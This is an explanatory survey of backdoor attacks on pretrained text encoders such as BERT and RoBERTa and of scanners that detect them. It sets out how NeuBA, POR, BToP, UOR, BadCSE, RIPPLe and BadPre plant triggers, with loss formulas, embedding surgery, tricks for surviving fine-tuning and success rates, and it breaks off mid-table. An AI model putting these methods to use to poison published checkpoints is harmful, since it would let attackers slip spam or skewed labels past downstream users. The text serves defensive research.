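# Detecting task-agnostic backdoors in pretrained transformer encoders

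## Pretrained encoders, planted triggers and the scanning problem

A task-agnostic backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a pretrained language model without knowing what the model will later be used for. The attacker chooses a trigger, which may be a rare word, a phrase or a sentence pattern, and trains the model so that the trigger overrides the rest of any text it appears in. People who download the model and build a classifier on it inherit the behaviour. Detecting the backdoor means finding it in the published weights, called the checkpoint, before anyone builds on them. Research dates from about 2021 and deals mostly with encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa, which are commonly used in spam filters, toxicity detectors and search systems.

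### From text to a label

An encoder is a transformer that turns a text into vectors. Most research on these attacks and defenses uses BERT, introduced by Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018). BERT splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of about 30,000, and puts a special token, [CLS], in front of them. It converts each token to a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (12 in the base model, 24 in the large one). In each layer, an attention mechanism mixes information between positions. The output is one vector per token (768 numbers long in the base model), and each vector depends on the whole text.

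Pretraining needs no human labels. BERT was trained to predict a hidden 15% of the tokens from the words around them, and to tell from the [CLS] vector whether one passage really followed another. RoBERTa's developers kept the architecture but dropped the second task. Devlin and colleagues note in a footnote that the [CLS] vector is not a meaningful summary of a sentence until the model is fine-tuned. This matters for scanning because scanners usually examine the [CLS] vector before fine-tuning, when ordinary pretraining has only loosely constrained it.

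To get a classifier, the user adds a head. In BERT's case the head is a single matrix with one row per label: multiply it by the [CLS] vector and out comes one score per label, which a softmax turns into probabilities. For a two-label task on BERT-base that is 1,536 new numbers on top of 110 million old ones. The text influences the answer only through the [CLS] vector, so anyone who controls that vector controls the label. (Tasks such as finding names in a text use the vectors of all the tokens, and an attacker can go after those too.)

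There are two common ways to adapt a pretrained encoder to a task. Full fine-tuning changes all the encoder's weights along with the head, so every task needs its own copy of the model. Prompt-tuning keeps the encoder's weights fixed. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) froze T5, a model with both an encoder and a text-generating decoder, and trained only a few vectors placed in front of the input. Fine-tuning their largest T5 produces 11 billion parameters per task, while a prompt of five vectors has 20,480. Later variants add trained vectors at every layer.

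The choice between fine-tuning and prompt-tuning affects how long a backdoor lasts. Fine-tuning overwrites some of what the attacker planted, while prompt-tuning leaves it intact because the encoder is frozen. *LMSanitator* (Wei, Meng and colleagues, 2023) compared the two with training sets of different sizes and found that the backdoor gradually faded from fine-tuned models as the training data grew, but persisted in prompt-tuned ones. One frozen encoder may also serve many tasks at once, so a single backdoored download can affect all of them.

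Encoders are small and old by current AI standards, but people still have good reasons to download them. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) recommends them for jobs with inputs of limited length, such as classifying a text, scoring it for retrieval or marking a passage within it. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) compares paired encoders and decoders of up to a billion parameters and finds that the encoders are better at classification and retrieval.

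### A spam filter built on a bad download

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines backdoor poisoning as an attack that makes a model misclassify samples containing a particular pattern, called the trigger. In the original 2017 version, the attacker pasted a small patch onto some training images and changed their labels to the one he wanted. An attacker who tampers with a general-purpose encoder can't do this because he doesn't know the labels.

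*Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (Shen, Ji and colleagues, 2021) describes how the attack works. The attacker uploads a backdoored encoder to a public repository such as Hugging Face. An email provider downloads it, fine-tunes it as a spam filter and deploys it. The attacker then sends the filter test messages containing different triggers, finds one that produces the label "not spam", and adds it to real spam.

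It works because the attacker has trained the encoder to give nearly the same [CLS] vector for every text that contains a given trigger. This fixed output is called the target vector, a predefined vector or a predefined output representation. Text without a trigger still gets its normal vector. The provider's head assigns some label to the target vector, so every triggered message gets that label. Nobody can know in advance which label. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, fine-tuned the same backdoored BERT with different random seeds and found that a trigger's label changed from seed to seed. Attackers therefore plant several triggers with different target vectors, six in this case, and hope that at least one gets the label they need.

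The usual measure of damage is the attack success rate. For a label *c*, Zhang and colleagues define it as

ASR(*c*) = (triggered inputs misclassified as *c*) / (triggered inputs whose true label is not *c*).

With *c* as "not spam", this is the share of spam that gets through. They tested the attack on the Enron spam dataset. The clean and backdoored BERT filters both had an F1 score of 98.7 (F1 balances missed spam against false alarms), so a provider checking its filter in the ordinary way would not have noticed the backdoor. With a trigger inserted, 92.5% of the spam passed the BERT filter and 100% passed the RoBERTa filter.

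Those two figures are the best results over several fine-tuning seeds, so they overstate how reliably the attack usually works. Wei and colleagues ran three attacks on prompt-tuned spam filters and got success rates on Enron, averaged over three trials, from 13% to 99%, depending on the attack and the encoder. They counted an input as a success if any of the six triggers changed its label, which in this respect is a more lenient measure. Still, an attacker who can query the filter beforehand needs only one trigger that works.

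Planting a backdoor also takes few resources. Wei and colleagues started from the public weights of RoBERTa-base and poisoned the model in under 25 minutes on one RTX 3090 graphics card. Shen and colleagues published a backdoored model on Hugging Face, reported it, and received official confirmation of the threat.

### What the user has and what is missing

Suppose the provider wants to check the encoder before building anything. The provider has the weights, so it can run the model on any text, look at any layer and compute gradients. It can easily get clean sentences; Wei and colleagues used 2,000. It may also have a reference model, a checkpoint it assumes to be clean, such as the original BERT release when the suspect is a retrained BERT. But it can't rely on having a useful reference. Shen and colleagues point out that an attacker may attract users with a specialised biomedical model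 or with the newest architecture. The biomedical model's weights differ from the original's for legitimate reasons, and a clean version of the new architecture may not exist.

The provider lacks the trigger, the target vector and the attacker's training data. It may not have chosen a task either, in which case it has no class labels to check as possible attack targets. *Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same assumptions for the text encoders in image-and-text models such as CLIP: full access to the parameters, and no knowledge of the data, trigger, target or later use.

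Let *f*(*x*) be the encoder's output on a clean sentence *x*, and let *x* ⊕ *t* be the same sentence with a string *t* inserted. For attacks with a fixed target vector, the user wants to know whether there is a short *t* and a vector *v* such that *f*(*x* ⊕ *t*) ≈ *v* for practically every *x*.

Testing every possible trigger becomes impractical as triggers get longer. Wang and colleagues note that a vocabulary of *V* tokens gives *V*^*k* candidate triggers of *k* tokens. For BERT, that means 30,000 single tokens, which a user with enough time could test one by one, but 900 million pairs and 27 trillion triples. Even "cf", a common trigger in experiments, is a pair, because BERT's tokenizer splits it in two.

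### Why ordinary trigger inversion gets stuck

The standard alternative to brute force is trigger inversion, which uses gradients to search for the trigger. Most later scanners follow Neural Cleanse, an early scanner for image classifiers. For each label, it looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier assign that label to every input. In a clean classifier, all the labels need a fairly large change. If one label needs a much smaller change than the others, the scanner has probably found a backdoor and, roughly, its trigger.

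The procedure needs labels to go through. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) identifies this as the obstacle for encoders, because a raw checkpoint outputs vectors, none of which is a "wrong answer", so the search has no objective. Text is even harder to search than images, because pixels vary smoothly, whereas a gradient step away from one word's vector usually ends at a point that corresponds to no word.

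One workaround is to train a head on some task and scan the resulting classifier. Feng and colleagues tried this on an image encoder whose trigger mimicked a picture of the digit "one" from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. They built three classifiers on the encoder and ran two scanners, Neural Cleanse and ABS, on each.

| Classifier's task | Includes the attacker's target? | Neural Cleanse (flags above 2) | ABS (flags above 0.88) |
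| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| House numbers (SVHN) | yes | 2.18 | 1.00 |
| Everyday objects (STL-10) | no | 1.23 | 0.44 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | no | 1.49 | 0.36 |

Both scanners caught the backdoor only when the defender happened to pick the attacker's task, so the workaround requires knowledge that the user lacks. The result doesn't transfer to text in exactly this form, since an arbitrary target vector falls under some label whatever the task is. But the workaround has done no better there. Wei and colleagues supplied trained heads to PICCOLO, an inversion tool for text classifiers much like DBS, and it recovered none of the planted triggers.

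Scanners for raw encoders therefore look for a trigger's effect on the encoder's vectors instead of on labels. Most often, they search for a trigger that makes the vectors of unrelated sentences nearly identical.

### Two meanings of "task-agnostic"

A task-agnostic backdoor works on whatever task the victim chooses. *Task-Agnostic Detector for Insertion-Based Backdoor Attacks* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) addresses a different problem, and uses "task-agnostic" to describe its detector, TABDet, because one version of TABDet handles classifiers for several tasks.

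TABDet works only on models already trained for a task. It inserts 62,599 candidate trigger phrases into a handful of clean samples, records the scores the model gives to its possible answers, and compresses them into a summary of the same size for every task. A small neural network uses this summary to classify the model as clean or backdoored. Lyu and colleagues trained that network on 210 models, 102 of them backdoored, and tested it on another 210. The area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, was 0.98 for sentence classification, 0.93 for question answering and 0.86 for entity recognition.

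These results are good, but they don't carry over to a bare encoder, which has no task outputs to score. Fine-tuning the encoder first would supply outputs, but TABDet was tested on backdoors aimed at a known task's outputs, so its performance on an encoder with planted target vectors is unknown. The user would also need a large collection of models already labeled as clean or backdoored.

### What a scan has to answer

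A user first needs to know whether an encoder contains a backdoor. This is hard to determine because clean models can also contain features that behave like backdoors. Wang and colleagues found one in OpenAI's official CLIP that nobody had planted. NIST cites work showing that, without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. Every scanner therefore relies on an assumption about what attackers do, and has both a false positive rate, the share of clean models it flags, and a miss rate, the share of backdoored models it fails to flag.

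The user also wants to know which words trigger the backdoor, which vector they produce, or which units inside the network carry it. Any of these details makes the alarm easier to check. For example, anyone can insert a suspected trigger into new sentences and see whether the outputs converge.

When a scan finds a backdoor, Wei and colleagues propose that the developer either discard the checkpoint or keep it behind a filter that removes triggers from incoming text. Discarding it is easy when a clean equivalent exists, but a specialised model may not have one. The filter compares each output with the target vectors that the scan recovered, so it stops only the triggers whose vectors the scan has found.

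## How a trigger is tied to a fixed output vector

An attacker who wants a fixed target vector trains the encoder towards two goals. Text with the trigger should produce the target vector, and all other text should produce what it did before. Wei and colleagues write both goals as one minimisation, which covers three of the best-known attacks: NeuBA, POR and BToP. With θ for the encoder's weights and *v*ₜ for the target vector of trigger *t*, the attacker looks for the θ that minimises

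λₑ · E[ *L*ₑ( *f*(*x* ⊕ *t*; θ), *v*ₜ ) ] + λᵤ · E[ *L*ᵤ( *f*(*x*; θ) ) ].

E stands for an average over many sentences. The first loss, for effectiveness, measures how far the triggered outputs are from the target vector. The second, for utility, measures how much the model's handling of clean text has worsened. The two λs set the relative weight of the two losses. The formula contains no label or task.

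The second term keeps the model useful and also makes the target vector specific to the trigger. An encoder that output the target vector for every text would satisfy the first term perfectly, and Shen and colleagues warn that clean outputs do turn into the target vector if they are not constrained. The attacker therefore has to train the encoder to produce different outputs for text with the trigger and text without it, and a scan looks for that difference.

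Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Patronus*, measured it on BERT with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

| Outputs compared | Clean BERT | Backdoored BERT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different sentences, no trigger | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Different sentences, same trigger | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| A sentence without and with the trigger | 0.97 | 0.08 |

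In the clean model, the trigger has the same effect as any other odd word and barely changes a sentence's output vector. In the backdoored model, adding the trigger to any sentence produces nearly the same output vector, which is almost at a right angle to the sentence's original one.

### NeuBA, POR and BToP

NeuBA, the neuron-level backdoor attack by Zhang and colleagues, has an effectiveness term that ties each trigger to a vector at the [CLS] position. Its utility term continues pretraining, so the model keeps predicting hidden words in clean text while it learns the backdoor. This keeps the model competent but only loosely constrains the [CLS] vector of a clean sentence. Wei and colleagues found that NeuBA models lost noticeable accuracy on two of six tasks, and they suspect that some clean sentences also activate the backdoor.

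POR, which Shen and colleagues named after their term for the target vector ("predefined output representation"), holds clean outputs in place directly. A frozen copy of the original encoder serves as a reference. On clean text, the loss is the squared difference between the two models' outputs, summed over all the tokens. On triggered text, the same sum applies to every token except [CLS], whose output has to match the target vector:

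*L*(triggered) = Σ MSE(*T*ᵢ, *T*ᵢ′) over the other tokens + MSE(*T*[CLS], *v*).

Here *T*ᵢ is the output of the model under attack for token *i*, *T*ᵢ′ is the frozen copy's output, and MSE is the mean squared error.

Shen and colleagues built a hybrid from the original BERT's embedding table, which converts tokens to their first vectors, and the backdoored model's layers. On clean text, the hybrid's outputs had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the original's. On triggered text, the similarity was 0.00, and the hybrid matched the backdoored model to two decimal places. The reverse hybrid, with the backdoored embedding table and the original layers, behaved like the original model. The backdoor is therefore in the layers, and a user who compares embedding tables or checks that ordinary sentences still give the usual outputs will probably not notice it.

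*Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes BToP, an attack on classifiers that have no head on [CLS]. The user of such a classifier wraps each review in a template such as "It was [MASK]." and reads the label off the word the model predicts there, for instance "good" or "bad". BToP therefore ties the trigger to the output at [MASK]. Its utility term is word prediction, as in NeuBA. On RoBERTa-large classifiers with few training examples, the attack succeeded 99.5% of the time on average across six datasets, including fake news and hate speech. Xu and colleagues counted a success whenever any of six triggers changed a correct answer, so the figure measures how easily an attacker can cause an error, not whether he can choose which answer the classifier gives.

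A scanner that reads only [CLS] can therefore miss BToP. Scanners also need to check other outputs, because Shen and colleagues tied triggers to the average of all the token outputs, which some classifiers use in place of [CLS], and to the outputs of individual tokens. In a test on finding names in text, one trigger tied to individual token outputs cut accuracy on the names from 98.47% to zero, because the model labeled nearly all of them as ordinary words.

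### A four-dimensional example

Suppose an encoder outputs four numbers, and the target vector is *v* = (−1, −1, 1, 1). A user trains a spam filter on this encoder, and the trained head has a "spam" row of (2, 1, 0, 1) and a "not spam" row of (0, −1, 1, 1). Each score is the dot product of its row and the encoder's output.

| Text | Encoder output | Spam score | Not-spam score | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
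| Email A | (0.9, 0.2, −0.4, 0.3) | 2.3 | −0.3 | spam |
| Email B | (−0.5, −0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | −1.2 | 1.0 | not spam |
| Email A with trigger | (−1, −1, 1, 1) | −2 | 3 | not spam |
| Email B with trigger | (−1, −1, 1, 1) | −2 | 3 | not spam |

Any other email with the trigger gets the same two scores. Whatever matrix *W* the user's training produces, *Wv* is one fixed list of scores with one largest entry. Other weights might have made "spam" the largest, but then every triggered email would be classified as spam. The same holds for a head with more layers, since it also gives the same output whenever it gets the same input.

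Real encoders only approximate the target vector. Wei and colleagues found that the triggered outputs of a backdoored RoBERTa matched the target's signs but not its exact values. Such errors usually don't change the predicted label. In the example, the "not spam" row minus the "spam" row is (−2, −2, 1, 0), so *v* scores 5 points higher for "not spam" than for "spam". If every coordinate of the real output is within ε of the target, this lead shrinks by at most (2 + 2 + 1 + 0)ε = 5ε, so the label stays the same for any ε below 1.

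### Why attackers plant several vectors

Zhang and colleagues found that, with any given fine-tuning seed, most NeuBA triggers make the model predict one label nearly 100% of the time, but that the attacker can't know in advance which label.

One remedy is to tie two triggers to opposite vectors. Shen and colleagues point out that changing *v* to −*v* turns the scores *Wv* into −*Wv*. In the example above, (1, 1, −1, −1) scores 2 for spam and −3 for not spam, so a second trigger tied to it would produce the other label, spam. This can fail because many heads add a constant to each label's score, which doesn't change sign with the vector, and because fine-tuning moves the outputs, so the two vectors may not stay opposite.

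A simple calculation shows how much several vectors help. Suppose six target vectors fell under the labels independently and evenly. In a two-class task, they would all land on the same label with probability 2 · (1/2)⁶ = 1/32, so the attacker would have both labels with probability 31/32. With four classes there are 4⁶ = 4,096 possible assignments, and the number that use every label is

4⁶ − 4 · 3⁶ + 6 · 2⁶ − 4 = 1,560.

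That gives a probability of about 0.38. If an attacker needs only one particular label out of the four, the probability that at least one vector maps to it is higher, at 1 − (3/4)⁶, or about 0.82.

Real target vectors aren't independent, and how the attacker arranges them affects how many of a task's labels the triggers hit. Shen and colleagues compared two arrangements, both made of blocks of −1s and 1s. POR-1 has nine vectors. The first is all −1s, and each later vector changes another eighth of the coordinates to 1. POR-2 splits the coordinates into three blocks and uses all eight combinations of signs. For each arrangement, they measured the share of a task's labels that at least one trigger hit, averaged over ten runs. For comparison, the "if independent" columns below give 1 − (1 − 1/*c*)ⁿ, the expected share for *n* independent vectors and *c* labels.

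| Task | Labels | POR-1 measured | POR-1 if independent | POR-2 measured | POR-2 if independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AG News | 4 | 75% | 92% | 95% | 90% |
| Subjects | 4 | 77.5% | 92% | 90% | 90% |
| YouTube | 9 | 45.6% | 65% | 67.8% | 61% |
| YouTube, about twice the triggers | 9 | 58% | 86% | 82% | 85% |

POR-2 does about as well as independent vectors would. POR-1 does much worse, probably because neighbouring POR-1 vectors agree on seven eighths of their coordinates and so often fall under the same label.

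Extra triggers also help the defender, who can reject a checkpoint after finding only one of the planted vectors. A scan may also find blends of planted vectors. When Wei and colleagues inserted two triggers into the same text, they got a blend of the two target vectors, and their search recovered such blends along with the planted vectors.

### Reported success and later re-runs

Besides the Enron spam filters, Zhang and colleagues tested NeuBA on classifiers for movie reviews (SST-2) and toxic posts (OLID). The first two columns of numbers show the attack success rate for each label, and the last two show the models' performance on clean text.

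| Encoder and task | Positive / toxic / spam | Negative / not toxic / not spam | Clean model's score | Backdoored model's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, SST-2 | 100.0% | 93.0% | 93.6 | 93.2 |
| BERT, OLID | 99.9% | 91.9% | 80.7 | 80.7 |
| BERT, Enron | 99.2% | 92.5% | 98.7 | 98.7 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 96.7% | 99.7% | 95.4 | 95.5 |
| RoBERTa, OLID | 100.0% | 100.0% | 80.4 | 80.6 |
| RoBERTa, Enron | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.6 | 98.6 |

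Clean performance also barely changes on the other two tasks. The success rate for each label is that of its best trigger, and some of these rates vary widely between seeds. For BERT, the standard deviation was 14 points for "negative" and 16 for "not toxic". Four of the five seeds giving nearly 100% and the fifth giving 60 to 65% would produce about that much spread.

Other groups have had less success with NeuBA than its developers reported. Shen and colleagues tested the backdoored BERT that the developers had put on Hugging Face and got an average success rate of 31% over its six triggers, against 78% for POR with the same triggers. One NeuBA trigger worked 98.7% of the time and another only 6.5%. Part of the gap with the original results arises because averaging over triggers is stricter than counting the best trigger for each label, as the developers did. But Du, Li and colleagues (2023),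 in *UOR*, also counted the best trigger for each label, and with three triggers their attacks succeeded only slightly more often on NeuBA models than on clean ones (7.0% against 4.9% on SST-2, and 1.8% against 1.3% on Enron). Zhao and colleagues got higher rates with NeuBA, 76% on SST-2 and 31% on Enron, though POR-1 reached 100% and 59% in the same tests. These last two re-runs aren't fully independent, because three researchers worked on both.

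NeuBA's strength seems to depend a lot on the implementation. But all these figures come from fine-tuned classifiers, while a scan examines the checkpoint before fine-tuning. A trigger that no longer works in one user's fine-tuned classifier may have been clearly detectable in the downloaded checkpoint, and may still work for a user who keeps the encoder frozen.

POR's results cover more kinds of model. Besides BERT, Shen and colleagues planted two triggers in each of RoBERTa, DeBERTa, ALBERT, XLNet and BART, which pairs an encoder with a text-generating decoder. They fine-tuned each model on Amazon reviews and counted how many times they had to insert a trigger to change the label. The averages ranged from 1.00 to 3.13, and accuracy on clean reviews stayed between 93.5% and 95.9%.

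A trigger can be almost any text. Shen and colleagues used rare words, short strings, names, book titles and emoticons. They also used "the", which worked because the encoder had learned to produce the target vector only when the word occurred often enough, so a few ordinary uses did not activate the backdoor. A scan that inserts each candidate word once could miss such a trigger. A scan that tests single tokens could also miss a trigger made of several. BERT splits the trigger "uw" into "u" and "##w", and "u" alone never produced the target vector, however often the researchers inserted it.

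When Shen and colleagues uploaded their model to Hugging Face, they labeled it as backdoored to prevent harm. Their demonstration therefore shows that the platform didn't stop a backdoored model, but not how many users would have trusted an unlabeled one. NeuBA's developers published two models there, each with six triggers, and Wei and colleagues used both to test their scanner.

### Where the target vector comes from

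In NeuBA, POR and BToP, the attacker writes the target vectors by hand, which is the easiest case for a scanner. A vector made of long blocks of 1s and −1s is unlikely to resemble the output for any real sentence, and Wei and colleagues found that the outputs for triggered text are far from all others. A defender who has recovered the vector can also use its regular sign pattern to recognise triggered text, by counting matching signs.

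UOR, the attack that Du and colleagues propose, lets training choose the vectors. The attacker sorts the training sentences into groups, one for each trigger and one for clean text. Let *z*ᵢ be the encoder's output for sentence *i*. The effectiveness term is then a contrastive loss, averaged over every sentence *i* and every other sentence *p* in its group:

−log [ exp(*z*ᵢ · *z*ₚ / τ) / Σₐ exp(*z*ᵢ · *z*ₐ / τ) ].

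The sum runs over all sentences except *i*, and τ is a constant that sets how sensitive the loss is to differences. The loss is small when outputs are similar within groups and different between them. The outputs for each trigger therefore form a tight cluster, away from those for other triggers and clean text, without the attacker choosing a vector. As in POR, a clean copy of the encoder keeps the clean outputs in place. A variant, UOR-G, also uses gradients to choose the trigger words.

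This is meant to spread the vectors over more labels, and it did so in tests by Du and colleagues. They planted three triggers in BERT and tried six two-class tasks. POR-1 reliably hit both labels in one task, POR-2 in three, UOR in five and UOR-G in all six. On a ten-topic task with 15 triggers, the average success rate across labels was 24% for POR-2, 43% for UOR and 76% for UOR-G.

A scanner that looks for blocks of 1s and −1s would find none in a UOR model. But UOR's loss pulls triggered outputs together and pushes them away from clean ones. Hand-written vectors produce the same two effects, so a scanner that relies on this collapse and distance may still work.

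BadCSE takes its target vector from a real sentence. In *Apple of Sodom*, Chen, Xin and colleagues (2022) describe a third party who improves a trusted encoder's sentence vectors by contrastive training and adds a backdoor in the process. On a standard test of sentence similarity, raw BERT's [CLS] vectors scored 49.9, a clean model trained by the same method scored 86.3, and the backdoored one scored 86.1. This improvement gives users a good reason to download the backdoored encoder and an innocent explanation for why its weights differ from the original's.

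In BadCSE, the attacker picks a target sentence and trains the encoder to give every triggered text roughly that sentence's vector. The choice of sentence gives the attacker some control over the label without knowing the task. The main experiments use an enthusiastic line about a documentary, which a sentiment classifier will presumably label positive. With the stronger of two training methods, the attack succeeded 92% to 100% of the time on four sentiment tasks, but only 57% of the time on a task of telling subjective from objective sentences, where the classifier wasn't confident about the target sentence. Chen and colleagues got the same range, 57% to 100%, when they varied the target sentence. They trained only a small head on frozen sentence vectors, so these tests don't show how well BadCSE works when a user fine-tunes the whole encoder.

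Detection changes because the target vector lies among the outputs for ordinary text. A test for outputs outside the normal range may therefore fail. A test for collapse can still work, because triggered sentences still move away from their clean outputs and converge. Filtering is also harder, because a filter that rejects outputs close to the target vector could also reject clean text that resembles the attacker's sentence.

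BadCSE also has a version with no fixed target, in which the attacker trains the encoder to turn a triggered sentence's vector into the negative of its clean vector, so *f*(*x* ⊕ *t*) ≈ −*f*(*x*). When Chen and colleagues put a trigger into the similarity test, the correlation with human ratings went from 86 in the clean model to −82 in the backdoored one, so pairs that people rate as similar came out as dissimilar, and vice versa. But the triggered sentences don't converge. For any two clean vectors *a* and *b*, (−*a*) · (−*b*) = *a* · *b*, so two triggered sentences are as similar to each other as they were without the trigger, and a test for collapse gives the same result with or without it.

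## Planted backdoors without a fixed output vector

Some backdoors planted before fine-tuning have no fixed target vector. They include the version of BadCSE that reverses a sentence's vector and two better-known attacks, RIPPLe and BadPre. Wei and colleagues describe the leading task-agnostic attacks as if they all had target vectors, and they tested their scanner only on NeuBA, POR and BToP, which do. A user who scans only for target vectors could miss RIPPLe, BadPre and this version of BadCSE.

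RIPPLe is a steering backdoor, in which the attacker wants a particular label, such as "not spam", while BadPre is a disrupting backdoor, which is meant to cause any wrong answer. NeuBA and POR are also steering backdoors, but the attacker learns which label each trigger produces only after the model has been fine-tuned.

### RIPPLe: a backdoor for a guessed task

A user's fine-tuning may overwrite a backdoor, so the attack in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) accounts for fine-tuning in advance. The attacker guesses the user's task, such as sentiment classification, and finds a public dataset to use as a proxy. The attacker then adds a head to the encoder, inserts triggers into half of the proxy texts and trains the model to give those texts a chosen label.

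Let *L*_P be the poisoning loss, which is low when triggered texts get the attacker's label, and *L*_FT the ordinary loss on the clean proxy task. If the user takes one fine-tuning step with learning rate η, the poisoning loss changes by about

−η ∇*L*_P(θ) · ∇*L*_FT(θ).

Each gradient ∇ is the direction in which its loss rises fastest. When the two gradients conflict, their dot product is negative, so a step that improves the user's classifier also weakens the backdoor. RIPPLe (short for "restricted inner product poison learning") therefore minimises

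*L*_P(θ) + λ max(0, −∇*L*_P(θ) · ∇*L*_FT(θ)).

This is the poisoning loss plus a penalty for conflicting gradients, scaled by λ. Suppose a model has two weights, with ∇*L*_P = (1, −2) and ∇*L*_FT = (3, 2). The dot product is 3 − 4 = −1, so a fine-tuning step with η = 0.1 raises the poisoning loss by about 0.1, and the penalty is λ. If ∇*L*_FT were (3, 1), the dot product would be 1, the same step would strengthen the backdoor, and there would be no penalty.

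Kurita and colleagues add a step called embedding surgery to RIPPLe and call the combined method RIPPLES. The triggers are rare words that hardly ever appear in the user's data, so fine-tuning barely changes their embeddings. The attacker picks ten common words that signal the target label, such as "great" and "amazing" for "positive", and averages their embeddings from a model fine-tuned on clean data. He then replaces each trigger's embedding with this average before RIPPLe training begins.

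They tested it on BERT with five rare triggers, such as "cf" and "mn". They inserted one trigger into each movie-review sentence, three into each social media post and 30 into each email. The label flip rate is the attack success rate for the label the attacker chose in advance. "Plain poisoning" means training on *L*_P alone.

| User's task and attacker's label | Attacker's data | Plain poisoning | RIPPLe | RIPPLES | Clean-text score, RIPPLES (clean model) |
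| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment (SST-2), positive | same as user's | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92.3 (92.9) |
| | IMDb | 14.5% | 99.8% | 100% | 92.2 |
| | Yelp | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92.3 |
| | Amazon | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92.4 |
| Toxicity (OffensEval), not toxic | same as user's | 99.2% | 100% | 100% | 79.3 (80.2) |
| | Jigsaw | 74.2% | 80.4% | 96.7% | 80.7 |
| | Twitter | 79.5% | 87.1% | 100% | 80.9 |
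| Spam (Enron), not spam | same as user's | 97.1% | 0.4% | 57.8% | 98.8 (99.0) |
| | Lingspam | 97.3% | 24.5% | 60.5% | 68.8 |

For sentiment and toxicity, RIPPLES works almost perfectly even when the attacker has never seen the user's data. Spam is much harder. With the user's own training data, RIPPLES got 57.8% of the spam through, while RIPPLe without the surgery did no better than a clean model. With Lingspam as the proxy, the filter's F1 score on ordinary email fell to 68.8, so a provider who tested it would have rejected it. Plain poisoning cut F1 further, to 41. Kurita and colleagues suspect that spam is hard to disguise because it contains strong signals of its own, such as repeated mentions of drugs and get-rich-quick schemes.

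The user's training settings also affect the attack's success. With a higher learning rate and smaller batches, the RIPPLES flip rate fell to 50–63% for sentiment, though it stayed above 80% for toxicity. In *Unmasking Backdoors*, Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025) re-ran the attack with a public toolkit. After they fine-tuned BERT on clean data, the RIPPLES trigger still worked 100% of the time on SST-2 and 98.5% of the time on news topics.

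Triggers can be real names as well as nonsense words. Kurita and colleagues used the names of five technology companies, including Airbnb and Nvidia, and the model classified every negative review that mentioned one as positive. A company could use such a backdoor to improve its own ratings.

RIPPLe is only partly task-agnostic. The attacker doesn't need the user's data or training settings, but must guess the task and fix the label in advance. Du and colleagues classify RIPPLES as task-specific for this reason. Still, the attacker can influence which task the user chooses, for example by advertising the checkpoint as a good starting point for sentiment analysis.

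### Finding RIPPLe with trial heads

RIPPLe's poisoning loss depends on the label and puts no direct constraint on the [CLS] vector. In a two-label task, the label depends only on one number, the difference between two scores, so a 768-dimensional [CLS] vector can vary in 767 directions without changing that number. Triggered texts therefore don't have to share one [CLS] vector, although they might. Kurita and colleagues didn't measure whether they do.

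A simpler attack provides some evidence of collapse. In *The Ripple Effect*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) used plain poisoning to backdoor BERT and three other models for one task. They then removed the head, froze the model and trained new heads for unrelated tasks. In one case, the backdoor made a model label movie reviews containing the trigger "Trump" as negative. A new head for sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 categories put 99.88% of the triggered texts under "animal", compared with 6% of the same texts without the trigger. So the trigger can override the rest of the text even in a task the attacker never considered, and a scan for collapsed outputs might detect the backdoor.

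But the attacker can hide most of this effect. Zhang and colleagues inserted the trigger into texts from four other tasks, kept the correct labels, and trained on these texts along with the backdoor. On BERT, the backdoor still worked at least 99.7% of the time on its intended task. On ten unrelated tasks left out of this training, the trigger mostly stopped shifting the labels. When the task was sorting shop products, the KL divergence between the label distributions with and without the trigger fell from 0.96 to 0.001, where zero means the distributions are identical.

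But the attacker can't hide the effect on the intended task without giving up the backdoor. A user could therefore freeze the encoder, train trial heads for likely targets such as sentiment, toxicity and spam, and use the word-by-word check proposed by Kurita and colleagues to look for words that push most texts towards one label. Having to guess the task is less of a problem here than in the image experiment by Feng and colleagues, because the attacker also had to guess and probably chose a common task. A user who already knows the task needs only one head. No study seems to have tried trial heads on a raw RIPPLe checkpoint, so this is only a suggestion.

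Embedding surgery may leave another trace, because it gives all the triggers the same embedding before RIPPLe training, an average of the embeddings of words like "great". If training doesn't move the triggers far apart, a user could search the embedding table for rare tokens whose embeddings nearly coincide, or lie unusually close to those of words of praise. This search is also untested, and it wouldn't detect RIPPLe used without the surgery.

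### BadPre: wrong words after a trigger

*BadPre* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that doesn't require guessing the downstream task. The attacker continues the public BERT's word-prediction training on a mixture of clean and poisoned text. In clean text, the model learns to predict the hidden word as usual. In poisoned text, the attacker inserts a trigger at a random position and replaces the correct answer with a random word from the training data.

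The random word is unrelated to the sentence, so the model can't learn to predict it from context. Suppose the attacker draws each word *w* with probability *q*(*w*). The average loss, −Σ *q*(*w*) log *p*(*w*), is smallest when the model's predicted distribution *p* equals *q*, whatever the sentence. A model that reached this minimum would ignore the context whenever the input contained a trigger.

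Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned the backdoored BERT into classifiers and other models for ten tasks. On clean text, most of them scored within about 1% of models built on the original BERT. The table shows some of the results with a trigger in the input. For tasks with two input texts, the trigger is in the first.

| Task | Measure | Built on clean BERT | Built on BadPre |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
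| Grammatical or not (CoLA) | Matthews correlation | 32.3 | 0 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | accuracy | 92.2 | 51.3 |
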